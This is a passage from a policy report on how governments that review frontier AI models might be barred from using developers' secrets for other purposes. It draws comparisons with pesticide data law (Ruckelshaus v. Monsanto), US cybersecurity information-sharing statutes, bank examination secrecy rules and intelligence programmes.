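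Foreign testing raises a related problem. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), it was unclear whether foreign governments could be trusted partners. If Washington asks a company to let American agencies test a model before Britain's AI Security Institute does, it has a legitimate reason, because the first tester can repair its own networks before more people learn what the model can do. But for some weeks the first tester also knows about flaws in its allies' networks that the allies don't know about. A rule against using test findings for other purposes would have to cover those weeks too.

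#### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic was about purpose limitation from the start. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025 and later sought assurances that the military wouldn't use its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department refused and wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

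In February 2026 the administration used two separate legal provisions to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation that keeps a company's products out of defence work. Anthropic therefore sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in California held one designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

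The government argues that an army can't plan around a tool whose maker might disable it during an operation, and that in a democracy elected officials, not a company's executives, should decide which lawful things the army does. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might redesign Claude to stop it from performing tasks the department considered authorised.

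That reasoning complicates purpose limits on safety reviews. A company that doesn't trust the government's promise about how it will use a model might build the limit into the model, for example by making the test version answer only test questions. The ruling shouldn't extend to a 30-day test, because the court was considering military systems that depend on Claude and a short test creates no such dependence. But a cautious company may wonder whether the department would recognize that distinction.

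The same department also has a part in the reviews, because it includes the NSA, whose director decides whether the next Claude counts as a covered model. The Pentagon could therefore stop buying Claude because it disliked the conditions and still receive a pre-release version under conditions that nobody outside can read. Exploiting this would probably be reckless, since Anthropic would stop cooperating if it found out, though it might not find out.

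#### The NSA and cryptography

In early December, the New York Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. The agency had made the request some weeks earlier and wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinates closely with it (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

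*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) adds that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre about unexpectedly fast progress. The companies hadn't broken the encryption in general use, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. OpenAI and Anthropic have since confirmed that they found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, and said these pose no immediate threat.

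The security case here is the strongest of the three. A method for breaking common encryption would expose banks, hospitals and dissidents, so as few people as possible should know it. The NSA also responded to such a warning as a safety agency should, publicly urging organisations to move to newer encryption and issuing guidelines for doing so.

But the NSA also breaks codes. It can use the same finding to decide which American systems to repair and to learn which foreign systems it might soon be able to read, and a small team that reports to the agency would supply both kinds of information. The agency would not need to copy weights or logs, because the valuable part of the finding is an idea. There is no evidence that the NSA has used what the companies told it against anyone, but if it used such a finding well, nobody outside would know for decades.

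VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei considers the government's handling of the encryption problem smart and proactive, which may be fair on the substance. But the review has no published criteria, and a company whose model was rejected would find it hard to complain publicly that officials also misused the model.

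Congress could use bills such as the Frontier Act to write limits into law. Until it does, a change of policy or personnel can alter any protection the framework offers.

### Private auditors under the White House accord

On 29 September, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. The accord's commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported in December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

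Like METR, these auditors could keep raw material from the government, but a voluntary accord can't stop a federal agency from lawfully demanding their files. A use limit that binds only the auditor would not apply once an official had the files.

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the task force that set the deadline for hiring auditors, and he also oversees the NSA. An audit contract that lets the task force read the full findings should therefore specify whether Clayton's intelligence staff may read them too, and how they may use them.

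## Can a regulator be kept from using a company's secrets for industrial policy?

An official who has read an auditor's file can help a favoured company without showing the file to anyone. American courts faced this problem long before AI, in a dispute over pesticides.

### The pesticide case

To sell a pesticide in the United States, a company must register it with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and submit tests of its effects on health and the environment. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on such data. A 1978 law let the EPA publish much of it, and also let the agency rely on one company's data when it assessed a later company's application for a similar product. The later company could then avoid repeating the tests, even if it never saw the data. Monsanto sued, arguing that the government was taking its property without paying, which the Fifth Amendment forbids.

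In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property. Whether the EPA's use of Monsanto's trade secrets was a taking depended on what the law guaranteed when the company submitted the data.

| Date of submission | What the law promised | Could use for a rival be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing about use | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | No disclosure of trade secrets, and no use for another applicant without consent | Yes, if Monsanto had marked the data as trade secrets and didn't receive adequate compensation |
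| From 1 October 1978 | Ten years of exclusive use for data on new active ingredients, and offers of payment from rivals for up to 15 years | No, if the EPA kept to these terms |

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose company secrets without authority. The Court held that the Act did not guarantee confidentiality for the early data, and gave even less assurance that the agency would not use the data internally. Eight years later, in the Spanish Banks case, the EU's Court of Justice took nearly the opposite view and treated a duty of secrecy as a limit on use.

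Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed with her colleagues about the early data. She thought publishing it would be a taking, because criminal penalties for disclosure gave companies good reason to expect secrecy. She was less sure about use inside the agency and wanted the trial court to examine it further. That court had already found that the agency's policy before 1970 was not to use one company's data for another without permission. The majority replied that nobody had shown the policy was public or amounted to an explicit guarantee. Only two rivals had obtained registrations with Monsanto's data before October 1972, and Monsanto hadn't known about either in advance.

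So a written promise protects a company in a way that an agency's good habits don't. An AI developer relying on the use requirement in Trump's executive order would probably have to show that the unpublished framework contains such a promise.

The ruling on the later data gives companies less protection. Monsanto knew the 1978 terms when it submitted that data in return for permission to sell its products, so it couldn't object when the EPA followed them. Congress can therefore permit a good deal of reuse by announcing it in advance. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisin growers, the Supreme Court limited this reasoning by refusing to treat ordinary sales of produce as a special benefit that the government grants in exchange for property. A model that can help someone grow a pathogen seems closer to a pesticide than to produce, but a court would have to decide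 whether permission to sell it counts as such a benefit.

### Money instead of a ban

The trial court had ordered the EPA to stop using the data. The Supreme Court set that order aside because Monsanto could claim compensation afterwards under the Tucker Act, which lets people sue the federal government for money. It also rejected the argument that the EPA would be taking the data for a private purpose. Rivals would gain most directly, but the Court accepted Congress's aims of avoiding duplicate tests and increasing competition as a public purpose. A government can therefore have a lawful industrial policy that uses one company's secrets to help another, if it compensates the company when it had promised not to use them that way.

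Compensation is a better remedy for this harm than for some others, because a company's lead over a rival has a market value, while the misuse of a model for hacking is hard to price. The 1978 law also provides a precedent for settling the amount, since it sent disputes about payment to arbitration. But AI training methods lose their value much faster than pesticide data. The trial court found that a pesticide could take 14 to 22 years to develop, so ten years of exclusive use was a reasonable reward. Ten years would be far too long for a training method, which could lose most of its value during a three-year lawsuit.

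Purpose limitation also differs from exclusive use. Suppose a reviewer learns that one developer has built an excellent detector for sabotage by its own model, and then uses the technique to test a competitor's model. A rule that limited the technique to safety reviews would allow this. The promise Monsanto received between 1972 and 1978 would have prohibited it, because that promise tied trade secrets to the application they came with. Developers would prefer the stricter promise, but it could force a safety agency to ignore a good test. A purpose limit seems better for safety techniques, perhaps with payment to whoever invented them.

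### The use bars Congress has written

Congress has passed several cybersecurity laws that explicitly bar certain uses of information. The table uses the wording of the U.S. Code (2024) to compare three of these laws with a section of the Defense Production Act that protects only secrecy.

| Law | Information covered | Limit on use | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 | Security information that companies volunteer about systems such as power grids | No use "for purposes other than the purposes of this part" without written consent | Criminal investigations and prosecutions, disclosure to Congress and its auditors |
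| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Signs of cyber threats, and defences against them | Use "solely for" listed purposes | The list includes some serious crimes, and the information can inform cybersecurity rules |
| Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 | Reports of cyberattacks and ransom payments, including compulsory reports | Use "solely for" a similar list, and no use to regulate the company that reported | Agencies that accept these reports in place of their own may use them to regulate |
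| Defense Production Act, section 705 | Information that the president demands from industry | None | Not applicable, though the president can lift secrecy for national defence |

The 2002 law comes closest to barring the use of company secrets for industrial policy. If an electricity company told the Department of Homeland Security about a weakness in its network, an official who used the report to decide on a subsidy would break the law. But the law covers only information that companies submit to that department with a written statement asking for protection. The submission must also be voluntary, which the U.S. Code defines to mean that the agency didn't use a legal power to compel it. Information submitted as a basis for a licensing decision doesn't count as voluntary either. If critics are right that American model reviews amount to licensing, developers would have trouble using this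 law even for information about infrastructure.

The law also bars any authority from using the information "directly" in a civil case without consent if the company submitted it in good faith, but the word "directly" seems to leave room for derivative use. Officials who disclose the information face a fine, up to a year in prison and removal from their jobs, but the criminal penalty doesn't mention officials who misuse it without disclosing it. The law gives companies no right to sue to enforce it.

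The 2015 law is more thorough. The U.S. Code bars federal, state, tribal and local governments from using the information to regulate a company's lawful activities, apart from the exception for cybersecurity rules. Inspectors general must also report to Congress every two years on whether agencies used the information appropriately and how often they used it to prosecute people. Regular inspection is valuable because a company that shares a threat report can't see what happens to it inside the government, while inspectors can.

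Congress has extended the 2015 law several times for short periods, most recently in a stopgap funding bill that keeps it in force until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it through 2035 (DiMolfetta 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). If the law lapses, its rules will still cover information that companies shared before the expiry date. Any bar on using information from model reviews for other purposes should work the same way, or an agency could wait for the bar to expire and then use what it had already collected.

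These restrictions cover little of what a model review produces. A new hacking technique found in a test might count as a threat indicator, but a training log would not.

A regulator can accept limits on how it uses information it has the power to demand, though some people argue otherwise. In the 2022 law, Congress required companies to report cyberattacks and still limited what officials could do with the reports. Under the U.S. Code, officials can draw on the reports when writing general cybersecurity rules, but they can't take enforcement action against a company based solely on its own report. This division is sensible because the government can still learn from attacks.

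The Defense Production Act has no such clause. It lets the president demand information from industry, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. Section 705 makes unauthorised disclosure of confidential answers a crime but doesn't restrict how officials use them. In 2023, President Biden issued an order under the Act requiring AI developers to report their largest training runs, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. While the order was in force, officials had to protect those reports from outsiders, but section 705 didn't stop them from using the reports to plan support for American industry, and they could have defended that use as proper given the Act's aims.

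### The FRONTIER bill

In July 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, in the U.S. House of Representatives. It would write much of the review of frontier models into law and create an Under Secretary for AI Security in the Commerce Department. The largest developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed private assessor. The assessor could see unredacted records, interview staff and examine systems as far as the assessment reasonably required. It would report at least every six months.

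The government could then see much of what the assessor saw. The Under Secretary and the attorney general could each obtain the unredacted assessment and its "supporting materials" on request. The bill doesn't define these materials, so they could include training logs that the assessor relied on. Developers and assessors would have to keep the supporting materials for at least five years.

Under the bill, only staff with "a specific need to know" could read the incident and risk reports that developers file. Assessment material that reaches the Under Secretary would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The exemption doesn't mention copies that go to the attorney general, so those could be withheld only under the general protection for trade secrets. The Under Secretary would also have to write rules for handling sensitive information securely and protecting trade secrets.

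None of the bill's nine sections restricts what officials may use the material for.

The need-to-know rule is a poor substitute. It doesn't cover the assessments and supporting materials, which are likely to reveal the most about how a company builds its models. It also depends on an official's duties, so a Commerce Department official whose job includes strengthening American AI companies could plausibly claim to need a report that shows why one of them is ahead.

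The bill is also unclear about how much state attorneys general would see. One clause gives them a redacted copy of each assessment, while another lets them opt in to receive the assessment reports and doesn't mention redaction. If those reports are unredacted, a developer's secrets could end up in dozens of state offices, each with the interests of local employers to consider.

Obernolte's bill lets developers go to court to stop officials from misusing their power over models, but it provides no comparable way to stop them from misusing information. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, but only by following the bill's procedure. If an official restricted a model on that ground in any other way, the developer could ask a federal court to block the restriction.

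Under the reasoning in *Monsanto*, a developer would be in much the same position as a pesticide company before 1972, when the law didn't address how the government could use company secrets. The Under Secretary could help by adding an explicit restriction on use to the trade secret rules. This would probably count as a promise, since the Court spoke of a "governmental guarantee", but a successor could withdraw it for future submissions, so a sentence in the statute would be safer.

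### The Latta amendment and the state laws

A month earlier, Representative Bob Latta had proposed such a sentence in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), published by the U.S. House of Representatives. The print is the text of the annual defence bill, according to the House Rules Committee's *H.R. 8800* (2026).

Latta's proposal concerns antitrust law, not inspections. It would let AI companies share information about security risks, and agree to delay or limit a model, without breaking the rules against collusion. Before agreeing on a delay, they would have to send the attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission a written notice describing the risk and the planned restriction. Officials could use the notice "solely" to seek a court order against companies that acted in bad faith or harmed competition unreasonably. The same limit would cover any information derived from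 the notice that revealed its substance, so officials couldn't avoid the limit by circulating a summary.

Under the proposal, a company that received a competitor's information would be entitled to the antitrust exemption only if it used the information for AI security and had reasonable internal controls against other uses. It would have to prove in court that it had acted in good faith and for the permitted purpose, which gives its lawyers a strong reason to keep the information away from the sales team. The proposal includes no comparable penalty for officials who misuse a notice.

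If Congress adopted both texts unchanged, the result would be odd. The government would face strict limits on how it could use a two-page notice about a planned pause, but none on how it could use the files that show how a company trains its models. Congress could copy the wording of those limits into the text that covers the training files with very little work.

State laws don't fill the gap. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, exempts developers' incident reports from public-records requests but lets the state's emergency office and attorney general share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security, but the law doesn't limit how recipients use the reports. New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to report serious incidents to the state.

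These reports should contain much less than an auditor's file, so the lack of a bar on using them for other purposes matters less. Both laws may also lose much of their force under the FRONTIER bill. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names them as targets of a clause that would stop states from imposing their own rules on frontier-risk transparency, audits and incident reports.

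### When a training recipe reaches the wrong official

Suppose a developer has found a way to train a model with half the usual computing power by changing the order in which the model sees its data, and an assessor has recorded the method. Suppose also that the FRONTIER bill has become law, and a Commerce Department official requests the assessor's file. The same official helps award technology subsidies, and the government owns shares in the developer's main rival. This scenario is plausible, since the US government agreed in August 2025 to convert chip subsidies and other funding into a stake of about 10% in Intel.

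If the official emails the recipe to the rival, the Trade Secrets Act makes that a crime unless some law authorises it. The developer can't sue under that Act, as the Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), but it can ask a court to review an agency's formal decision to release information. Its best remedy is probably to sue the rival under ordinary trade-secret law, which it could do if the rival knew, or should have known, that the official had no right to pass on the recipe. A court could then order the rival to stop using it.

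A hint would be harder to deal with. The official might just suggest that the rival's engineers reconsider the order of their training data. Federal ethics rules forbid employees to misuse non-public information to further someone else's private interests, including by giving advice. But only the government can enforce those rules, usually by disciplining the employee, and the developer could not complain until it found out about the conversation.

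The official could also use the secret without disclosing it. Suppose the rival applies for a subsidy to try a similar method, and the official approves it because the developer's file shows that the method works. The official has disclosed nothing, so the Trade Secrets Act doesn't apply. The bill doesn't bar officials from using the information this way, and without a promise of exclusive use the developer would struggle to win compensation under *Monsanto*. The official could answer an ethics complaint by pointing out that the subsidy served government policy. The ban on American spying for commercial advantage wouldn't help either, since reading a file under a legal right of access isn't espionage.

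The public shareholding makes the official's position more awkward, but not necessarily unlawful. The main criminal law on conflicts of interest covers officials' own finances and those of people and organisations close to them, such as a spouse or an outside employer. It would normally bar an official who owned $50,000 of the rival's shares from taking part in decisions that affect the company, but not one who managed a $10 billion stake for the taxpayer.

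Suppose Congress had added a clause letting officials use assessment material only to reduce catastrophic risks. Approving the subsidy because of the file would then be unlawful, and the developer could ask a court to set the award aside under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging agency decisions. *Monsanto* wouldn't necessarily limit the developer to compensation, because the Court ruled out injunctions only against uses that the law had authorised.

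A company that suspected an official had used its secrets to decide on a subsidy would have to prove why the official approved it, and the written reasons would be unlikely to mention the company's secret file. A rule separating staff would be easier to check. The department could bar anyone who reads assessment files from working on subsidies or public shareholdings for a year or two, and an inspector could compare the two lists of names. The drawback is that few officials understand how frontier models are trained, and the subsidy office would want them too.

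## How do bank supervisors restrict the use of what examiners see?

Anthropic has compared METR's staff in its offices to bank examiners, who have one of the oldest forms of deep government access to private companies. Federal examiners have inspected the books of national banks in the United States since the 1860s. They read loan files, board minutes and security test results, and some work on site all year at the largest banks. According to JD Supra's *What's Privilege Got to Do With It*, they can also question a bank's lawyers in full and go through the lawyers' records, whereas legal privilege usually restricts securities investigators and prosecutors.

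Banks have to let examiners in, but secrecy also gives them a reason to be frank. A bank with many bad property loans can often work through them over a year or two if only its examiners know, but it may fail within a week if its depositors find out. Examiners can also write blunter criticism when nobody outside will read it. Most of the rules therefore deal with who may see the information, and the limits on how officials use it are scattered through the exceptions.

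### Who owns an examination report?

American regulators use the term "confidential supervisory information" for what examiners obtain or write, including the examination report, the bank's grade and the letters that follow. Under the current rules of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, this information belongs to the agency even when the bank has a copy. A bank generally needs the agency's approval before disclosing it (OCC bulletin, 2026). The bank can show the report to its directors and lawyers, but it can't publish the report to prove that an examiner is wrong.

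The agency can also use the bank examination privilege to keep its opinions out of most lawsuits. If shareholders sue a failed bank and ask for the examiners' comments, the agency can object. A federal appeals court held in 1992 that the privilege covers the agency's opinions and recommendations but not purely factual material, and that a judge can override it for good cause. The privilege belongs to the agency, so the bank can't waive it.

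A separate rule, 12 U.S.C. 1828(x), lets a bank give a privileged document to a supervisor without waiving the privilege against anyone else. In most other industries, a company that shows the government a confidential memo from its lawyers loses the privilege for that memo. K&L Gates cites a 2012 appeals court decision that such a disclosure waives privilege "as to the world at large". Lathrop GPM's *Protection for Privileged Information Disclosed to CFPB Clarified* describes a companion rule that lets supervisors share banks' privileged documents with other federal agencies without waiving the privilege.

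AI developers have no exception like the one for banks. If a developer gave the government's testing centre a legal memo about copyrighted books in its training data, authors suing the company could probably obtain it. Congress could fix this with a similar clause, which would let safety reviewers see more. But the companion rule for banks also makes it easier for agencies to share documents with each other, so an AI version would need to limit how they use them.

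### How gateways determine secondary use

The U.S. Code's *Disclosure of information from a bank examination report* makes it a crime for an examiner to disclose the names of a bank's borrowers without permission, but it does not cover how the names are used. How another authority may use the information depends mainly on the legal gateway through which it receives it.

| Gateway | Who receives the information | Limit on use |
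|---|---|---|
| US merger review | The attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission | They ask for what they consider necessary for antitrust review, and must keep it confidential |
| US Right to Financial Privacy Act, criminal referrals | The Justice Department | Criminal cases, some civil penalties and forfeitures, after which it must return the records |
| US cooperation with foreign supervisors | Foreign bank supervisors | The American agency must consider the disclosure appropriate for supervision, but the recipient promises only secrecy |
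| EU Capital Requirements Directive | Mainly other financial authorities | Bank supervisors may use it only for supervision, penalties and related court cases |
| UK Financial Services and Markets Act | Police, prosecutors and many listed public bodies | Criminal investigations, or the listed functions of each body |

Suppose an American examiner checking how a bank verifies its customers' identities copies 5,000 account files, many of which include copies of foreign passports. The police want the file of one murder suspect. The bank supervisor can send that file to the Justice Department if a senior official certifies that it may be relevant to a federal crime. The department may use it only for the purposes in the table.

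The immigration agency wants the files of every customer whose visa has expired. Overstaying a visa is usually a civil matter, so the criminal gateway doesn't apply. The Act's route for civil enforcement generally requires the government to notify each customer. But *12 U.S.C. § 3413* exempts bank examinations themselves from the Act, so the agency could argue that the limits on that route don't apply to files an examiner collected. In both cases, the receiving agency could keep every file secret from the public.

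### The European and British rules

The EU's Capital Requirements Directive separates secrecy from use more clearly. Article 53 forbids bank supervisors from disclosing confidential information except in summary form or in criminal cases, and Article 54 lists the purposes for which they may use it. Later articles let them share it with other bodies, including central banks, auditors and anti-money-laundering authorities. Government departments that write banking law can also receive it, mainly when supervision requires it, but the permitted recipients don't include an industry ministry seeking ideas to give a favoured bank.

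The EU's 2004 directive on investment firms had a similar limit, but it let an authority use information for other purposes if whoever supplied it agreed. If one supervisor passed a firm's file to another, the consent needed could be the first supervisor's rather than the firm's.

German banking law says the supervisor's staff may not "divulge or use without authorisation" the secrets they learn, even after they leave the job. The EU's rules for outside experts who inspect AI models do not include the wording about use.

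In *Baumeister* (2018), the Court of Justice of the European Union settled which information counts as confidential under the investment-firm directive. Ewald Baumeister had lost money in a Ponzi scheme run by a German company, Phoenix Kapitaldienst. After it collapsed, he asked the German financial supervisor for its file on the company, including a special audit report and internal correspondence, and the supervisor refused.

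The Court held that information in a supervisor's file is confidential only if it isn't public and disclosing it would probably harm the company, someone else or the system of supervision. The supervisor has to decide this when someone asks for the information, whatever its status when the supervisor received it. Business secrets normally lose their protection after five years, unless the company shows that they are still essential to its commercial position. Information about the supervisor's own methods can stay secret for longer.

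The ruling also affects use because the directive's limit on use applied only to confidential information. Once a business secret is no longer confidential, the limit stops applying to it. This is sensible for an old sales plan, but less so for a five-year-old AI model, which may still be able to write hacking tools.

The directive's exceptions were exhaustive but left room for judgement. In September 2018, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2018) held that supervisors may have to disclose secret information to protect someone's rights of defence or for use in civil proceedings, and that national authorities and courts must weigh the interests involved.

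Britain has a stricter rule but many exceptions. Section 348 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 forbids financial regulators, and anyone who gets confidential information from them, to disclose it without the consent of both the person who supplied it and the person it concerns. Section 349 lets the Treasury make exceptions by regulation, and its regulations permit disclosure for any criminal investigation, in Britain or abroad. Using information in breach of these regulations can be an offence even if the user doesn't disclose it, though the penalties are lighter than for unlawful disclosure.

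### The 2026 proposals to loosen the American rules

The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, both proposed new rules in the summer of 2026. The FDIC's *Disclosure of Information* (2026) explains that the agency hasn't significantly revised its rules in about 30 years and routinely approves many of the requests banks must make. The OCC (2026) goes further, arguing that the current rules put too much weight on confidentiality, get in the way of merger talks, and hide from the public how the agency supervises banks. Its proposal would also remove a reference to criminal penalties, which the OCC believes discourages lawful disclosures.

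The FDIC and OCC have proposed letting banks share confidential supervisory information with affiliates, many service providers, prospective senior executives and potential merger partners without asking permission first. The OCC would also let non-profits pool banks' information and publish anonymised results. Both agencies would open most records after 25 years. Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* (2026) welcomes the changes, partly because a technology company that runs a bank's payment app could then learn what examiners found wrong with it.

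Most private recipients outside the bank's corporate group would have to sign an agreement not to use the information for any other purpose. Under the OCC's version, they must also destroy or return the information afterwards, and the OCC can sue them for breaking the agreement. A potential merger partner could use the information only to assess the deal and couldn't mention the information in the contract. The OCC worries that companies would otherwise make mergers depend on an examination grade, which would put pressure on the examiners.

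Government recipients would get much easier terms. The OCC would require most federal agencies that demanded the information from a bank to promise in writing not to disclose it, but wouldn't require any promise about how they use it. The OCC could order a recipient to stop using information that the recipient had obtained without authorisation or was disclosing for the wrong purpose, but the bank could not.

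The FDIC's new rule would let its officials disclose information to any federal or state agency for "good cause". They would consider eight factors, including the recipient's intended use and whether the disclosure serves a legitimate law-enforcement purpose. An official could refuse the visa search because of how the information would be used, but a more willing official could approve it under the same standard unless another law prohibited it. The agency says it already works this way in practice, so the rule would at least let banks read the standard.

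Comments on both proposals closed on 5 October. The OCC asked whether its safeguards would stop a service provider from making a bank hand over its examination results as a condition of doing business. A bank would no longer be able to refuse such a demand on the grounds that the OCC forbids disclosure.

### Suspicious activity reports

Banks also send the government reports with a much broader purpose. A bank generally has to file a suspicious activity report with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) when it suspects a customer of money laundering or fraud involving transactions that total at least $5,000. It must not tell the customer. The legal purpose of these and other bank reports is to help with criminal, tax and regulatory investigations, and with intelligence work against terrorism.

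FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 financial year. It stores them in a database with other reports, such as those on large cash transactions. In 2019, FinCEN's director said that more than 12,000 people at over 350 federal, state and local agencies could search the database directly and ran about 30,000 searches a day.

A 2020 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that agencies had searched the database for about 133,000 cases in 2018, 31% more than in 2014. In a survey of six federal law-enforcement agencies, more than 72% of staff reported using the reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. One of the six was Homeland Security Investigations, which is part of the agency that carries out deportations.

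Suspicious activity reports are, if anything, more secret than examination files, since a bank can't confirm that one exists. Yet a detective can search them for a suspect whom the bank reported over a different matter without breaking a purpose limit, because the stated purpose covers most crimes. If a safety agency collected chat logs to "prevent serious harm", that purpose could similarly be broad enough to allow searches unrelated to the reason a log was collected.

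There is a good case for wide access to these reports, because it can connect what banks and police know separately. A bank may notice odd payments without knowing that they come from drug sales, while a police force in another state knows the dealer but not the account. The number of searches doesn't show how often this works, and in 2022 the same auditors called for the Justice Department to produce better statistics on how it uses the reports. People whom a bank wrongly suspects usually don't find out, so they can't complain.

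### The theft of the OCC's email

On 11 February 2025, the OCC noticed unusual activity involving an administrative account and its employees' mailboxes. Two months later, the OCC (2025) reported to Congress that an intruder had been reading employees' emails, some of which contained highly sensitive information about banks' finances. Tech Monitor, citing Bloomberg's unnamed sources, reports that the intruder read more than 150,000 emails, starting in June 2023. WBK's *OCC Reports Major Cybersecurity Breach to Congress* gives a similar number but dates the start to May 2024.

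Restrictions on how examiners use data don't prevent its theft, so some banks changed how they shared data with the OCC. The Paypers' *Banks restrict data transfers to OCC amid cybersecurity concerns* reports that Bank of America switched to channels it considered safer. Citigroup kept sharing data as before, reportedly because of conditions that regulators had already placed on it.

In July 2026, the three main federal bank regulators (the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC) published a common approach to banks' most sensitive files, such as network diagrams and detailed results of simulated attacks. In the *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach* (2026), they agree to consider reading these files at the bank or directly on its systems, or accepting redacted versions. Examiners can still take a copy if they need it for the record and their superiors approve. The agencies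 also promise to tell affected banks about a serious breach, even a suspected one, within 72 hours of having a reasonable basis to believe it happened and working out which banks it affects. Banks can't enforce these commitments in court.

SIFMA, a trade group for banks and securities firms, wants further restrictions. Its *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026) asks regulators to view most sensitive data, including AI models and suspicious activity reports, on systems that the supervised firm controls, which would record what examiners open and restrict copying. It mainly argues that every extra copy gives hackers another target, which is hard to dispute after the OCC breach.

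Viewing files on the bank's own system also helps with purpose limitation, because the bank might notice if an official searched its customer records for expired visas. But the bank can also watch an honest examiner and work out what the examiner suspects.

SIFMA weakens its case by saying banks should never share the results of simulated attacks or detailed network diagrams. An examiner needs the attack results to tell whether a bank's defences work, and a bank with poor defences would have even more reason to withhold them.

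### Does secrecy protect the supervisors?

When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The public learned this only after the failure, when the Federal Reserve published its review. Critics of examination secrecy argue that it hides slow or timid supervision until the damage is done. Investors might have forced the bank to act earlier if they had known about the warnings, and voters can't judge an agency's work without seeing it.

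Supervisors reply that publishing the warnings might have caused the same run a year sooner, and that examiners who expect publicity will write vaguer reports. Banks might also stop reporting problems voluntarily. These arguments are strong while a bank is open but much weaker once it has failed. They hardly apply to misconduct by an official, which can be disclosed without revealing the bank's condition.

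The OCC partly accepts the criticism, since it gives accountability as a reason for loosening its rules. But 25 years is far too long to wait to hold a supervisor to account, because most of the people involved will have retired. Inspectors general can investigate sooner. When a bank failure causes a large loss to the deposit insurance fund, the law already requires an inspector general to investigate what the supervisors did and publish a report.

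### What AI reviews can borrow

Fear of a bank run is a poor reason for secrecy about AI. If people learn that a chatbot failed a safety test, some may stop using it, but those who stop last don't lose their savings. A safety agency still has to protect trade secrets and avoid publishing instructions for an attack, but it has less reason to delay publishing its other findings.

Copying the American rule that inspection reports belong to the agency would also be a mistake. If a developer learned from such a report that officials had used its model to spy on a journalist, the developer might need the agency's permission to publish the evidence.

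Some rules for bank examiners would also work well for AI reviewers. A senior American examiner who has had continuing responsibility for a bank generally can't take a paid job there for a year after leaving the government. A similar rule for AI would have to cover the developer's competitors too, since they would gain the most from what a reviewer remembers.

Usage data is similar enough to bank records for gateways to work. Both are information about customers, and the immigration agency can't use either until someone hands it over or runs a search for it. A law can name who may receive the records, require a senior official to approve the transfer, and make the recipient return them.

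Model weights differ from bank records because an agency can run them. An examiner who has read a loan file has learned most of what it contains, which is one borrower's debts. An agency that holds a model's weights can use the model to write a new hacking tool every day, including for purposes that nobody had thought of when the agency received it. If the testing team uses the model this way itself, it passes no information to another agency and so needs no gateway.

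Viewing in place protects AI models less than it protects loan files. An examiner who reads a loan file on the bank's computer leaves with notes, but a reviewer who can send any prompt to a model on the developer's servers can already use it as a tool. The limit therefore has to apply to what reviewers ask the model to do, either through rules whose observance someone checks or through a protected environment that blocks tasks outside the review. Bank supervisors have never needed such a limit, so there is little in their rules to copy.

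## How well do purpose limits work inside intelligence programmes?

Intelligence agencies restrict what their staff may search for in material they already hold. Two American programmes, one for bank payments and one for emails and calls, each give analysts lawful access to a very large store of other people's records and try to control each search. Both have run for more than fifteen years, and auditors have counted the violations in the email and call programme.

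### The payment-tracking agreement

After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury began demanding records from SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. A message shows who sent money to whom, how much, and through which banks. Newspapers revealed this Terrorist Finance Tracking Program in 2006. When SWIFT moved its European messages to servers in Europe, the Treasury needed the EU's agreement to keep receiving them. The European Parliament rejected the first deal in February 2010. Because the EU still controlled the data, it could bargain for a second deal with stricter limits, which took effect that August.

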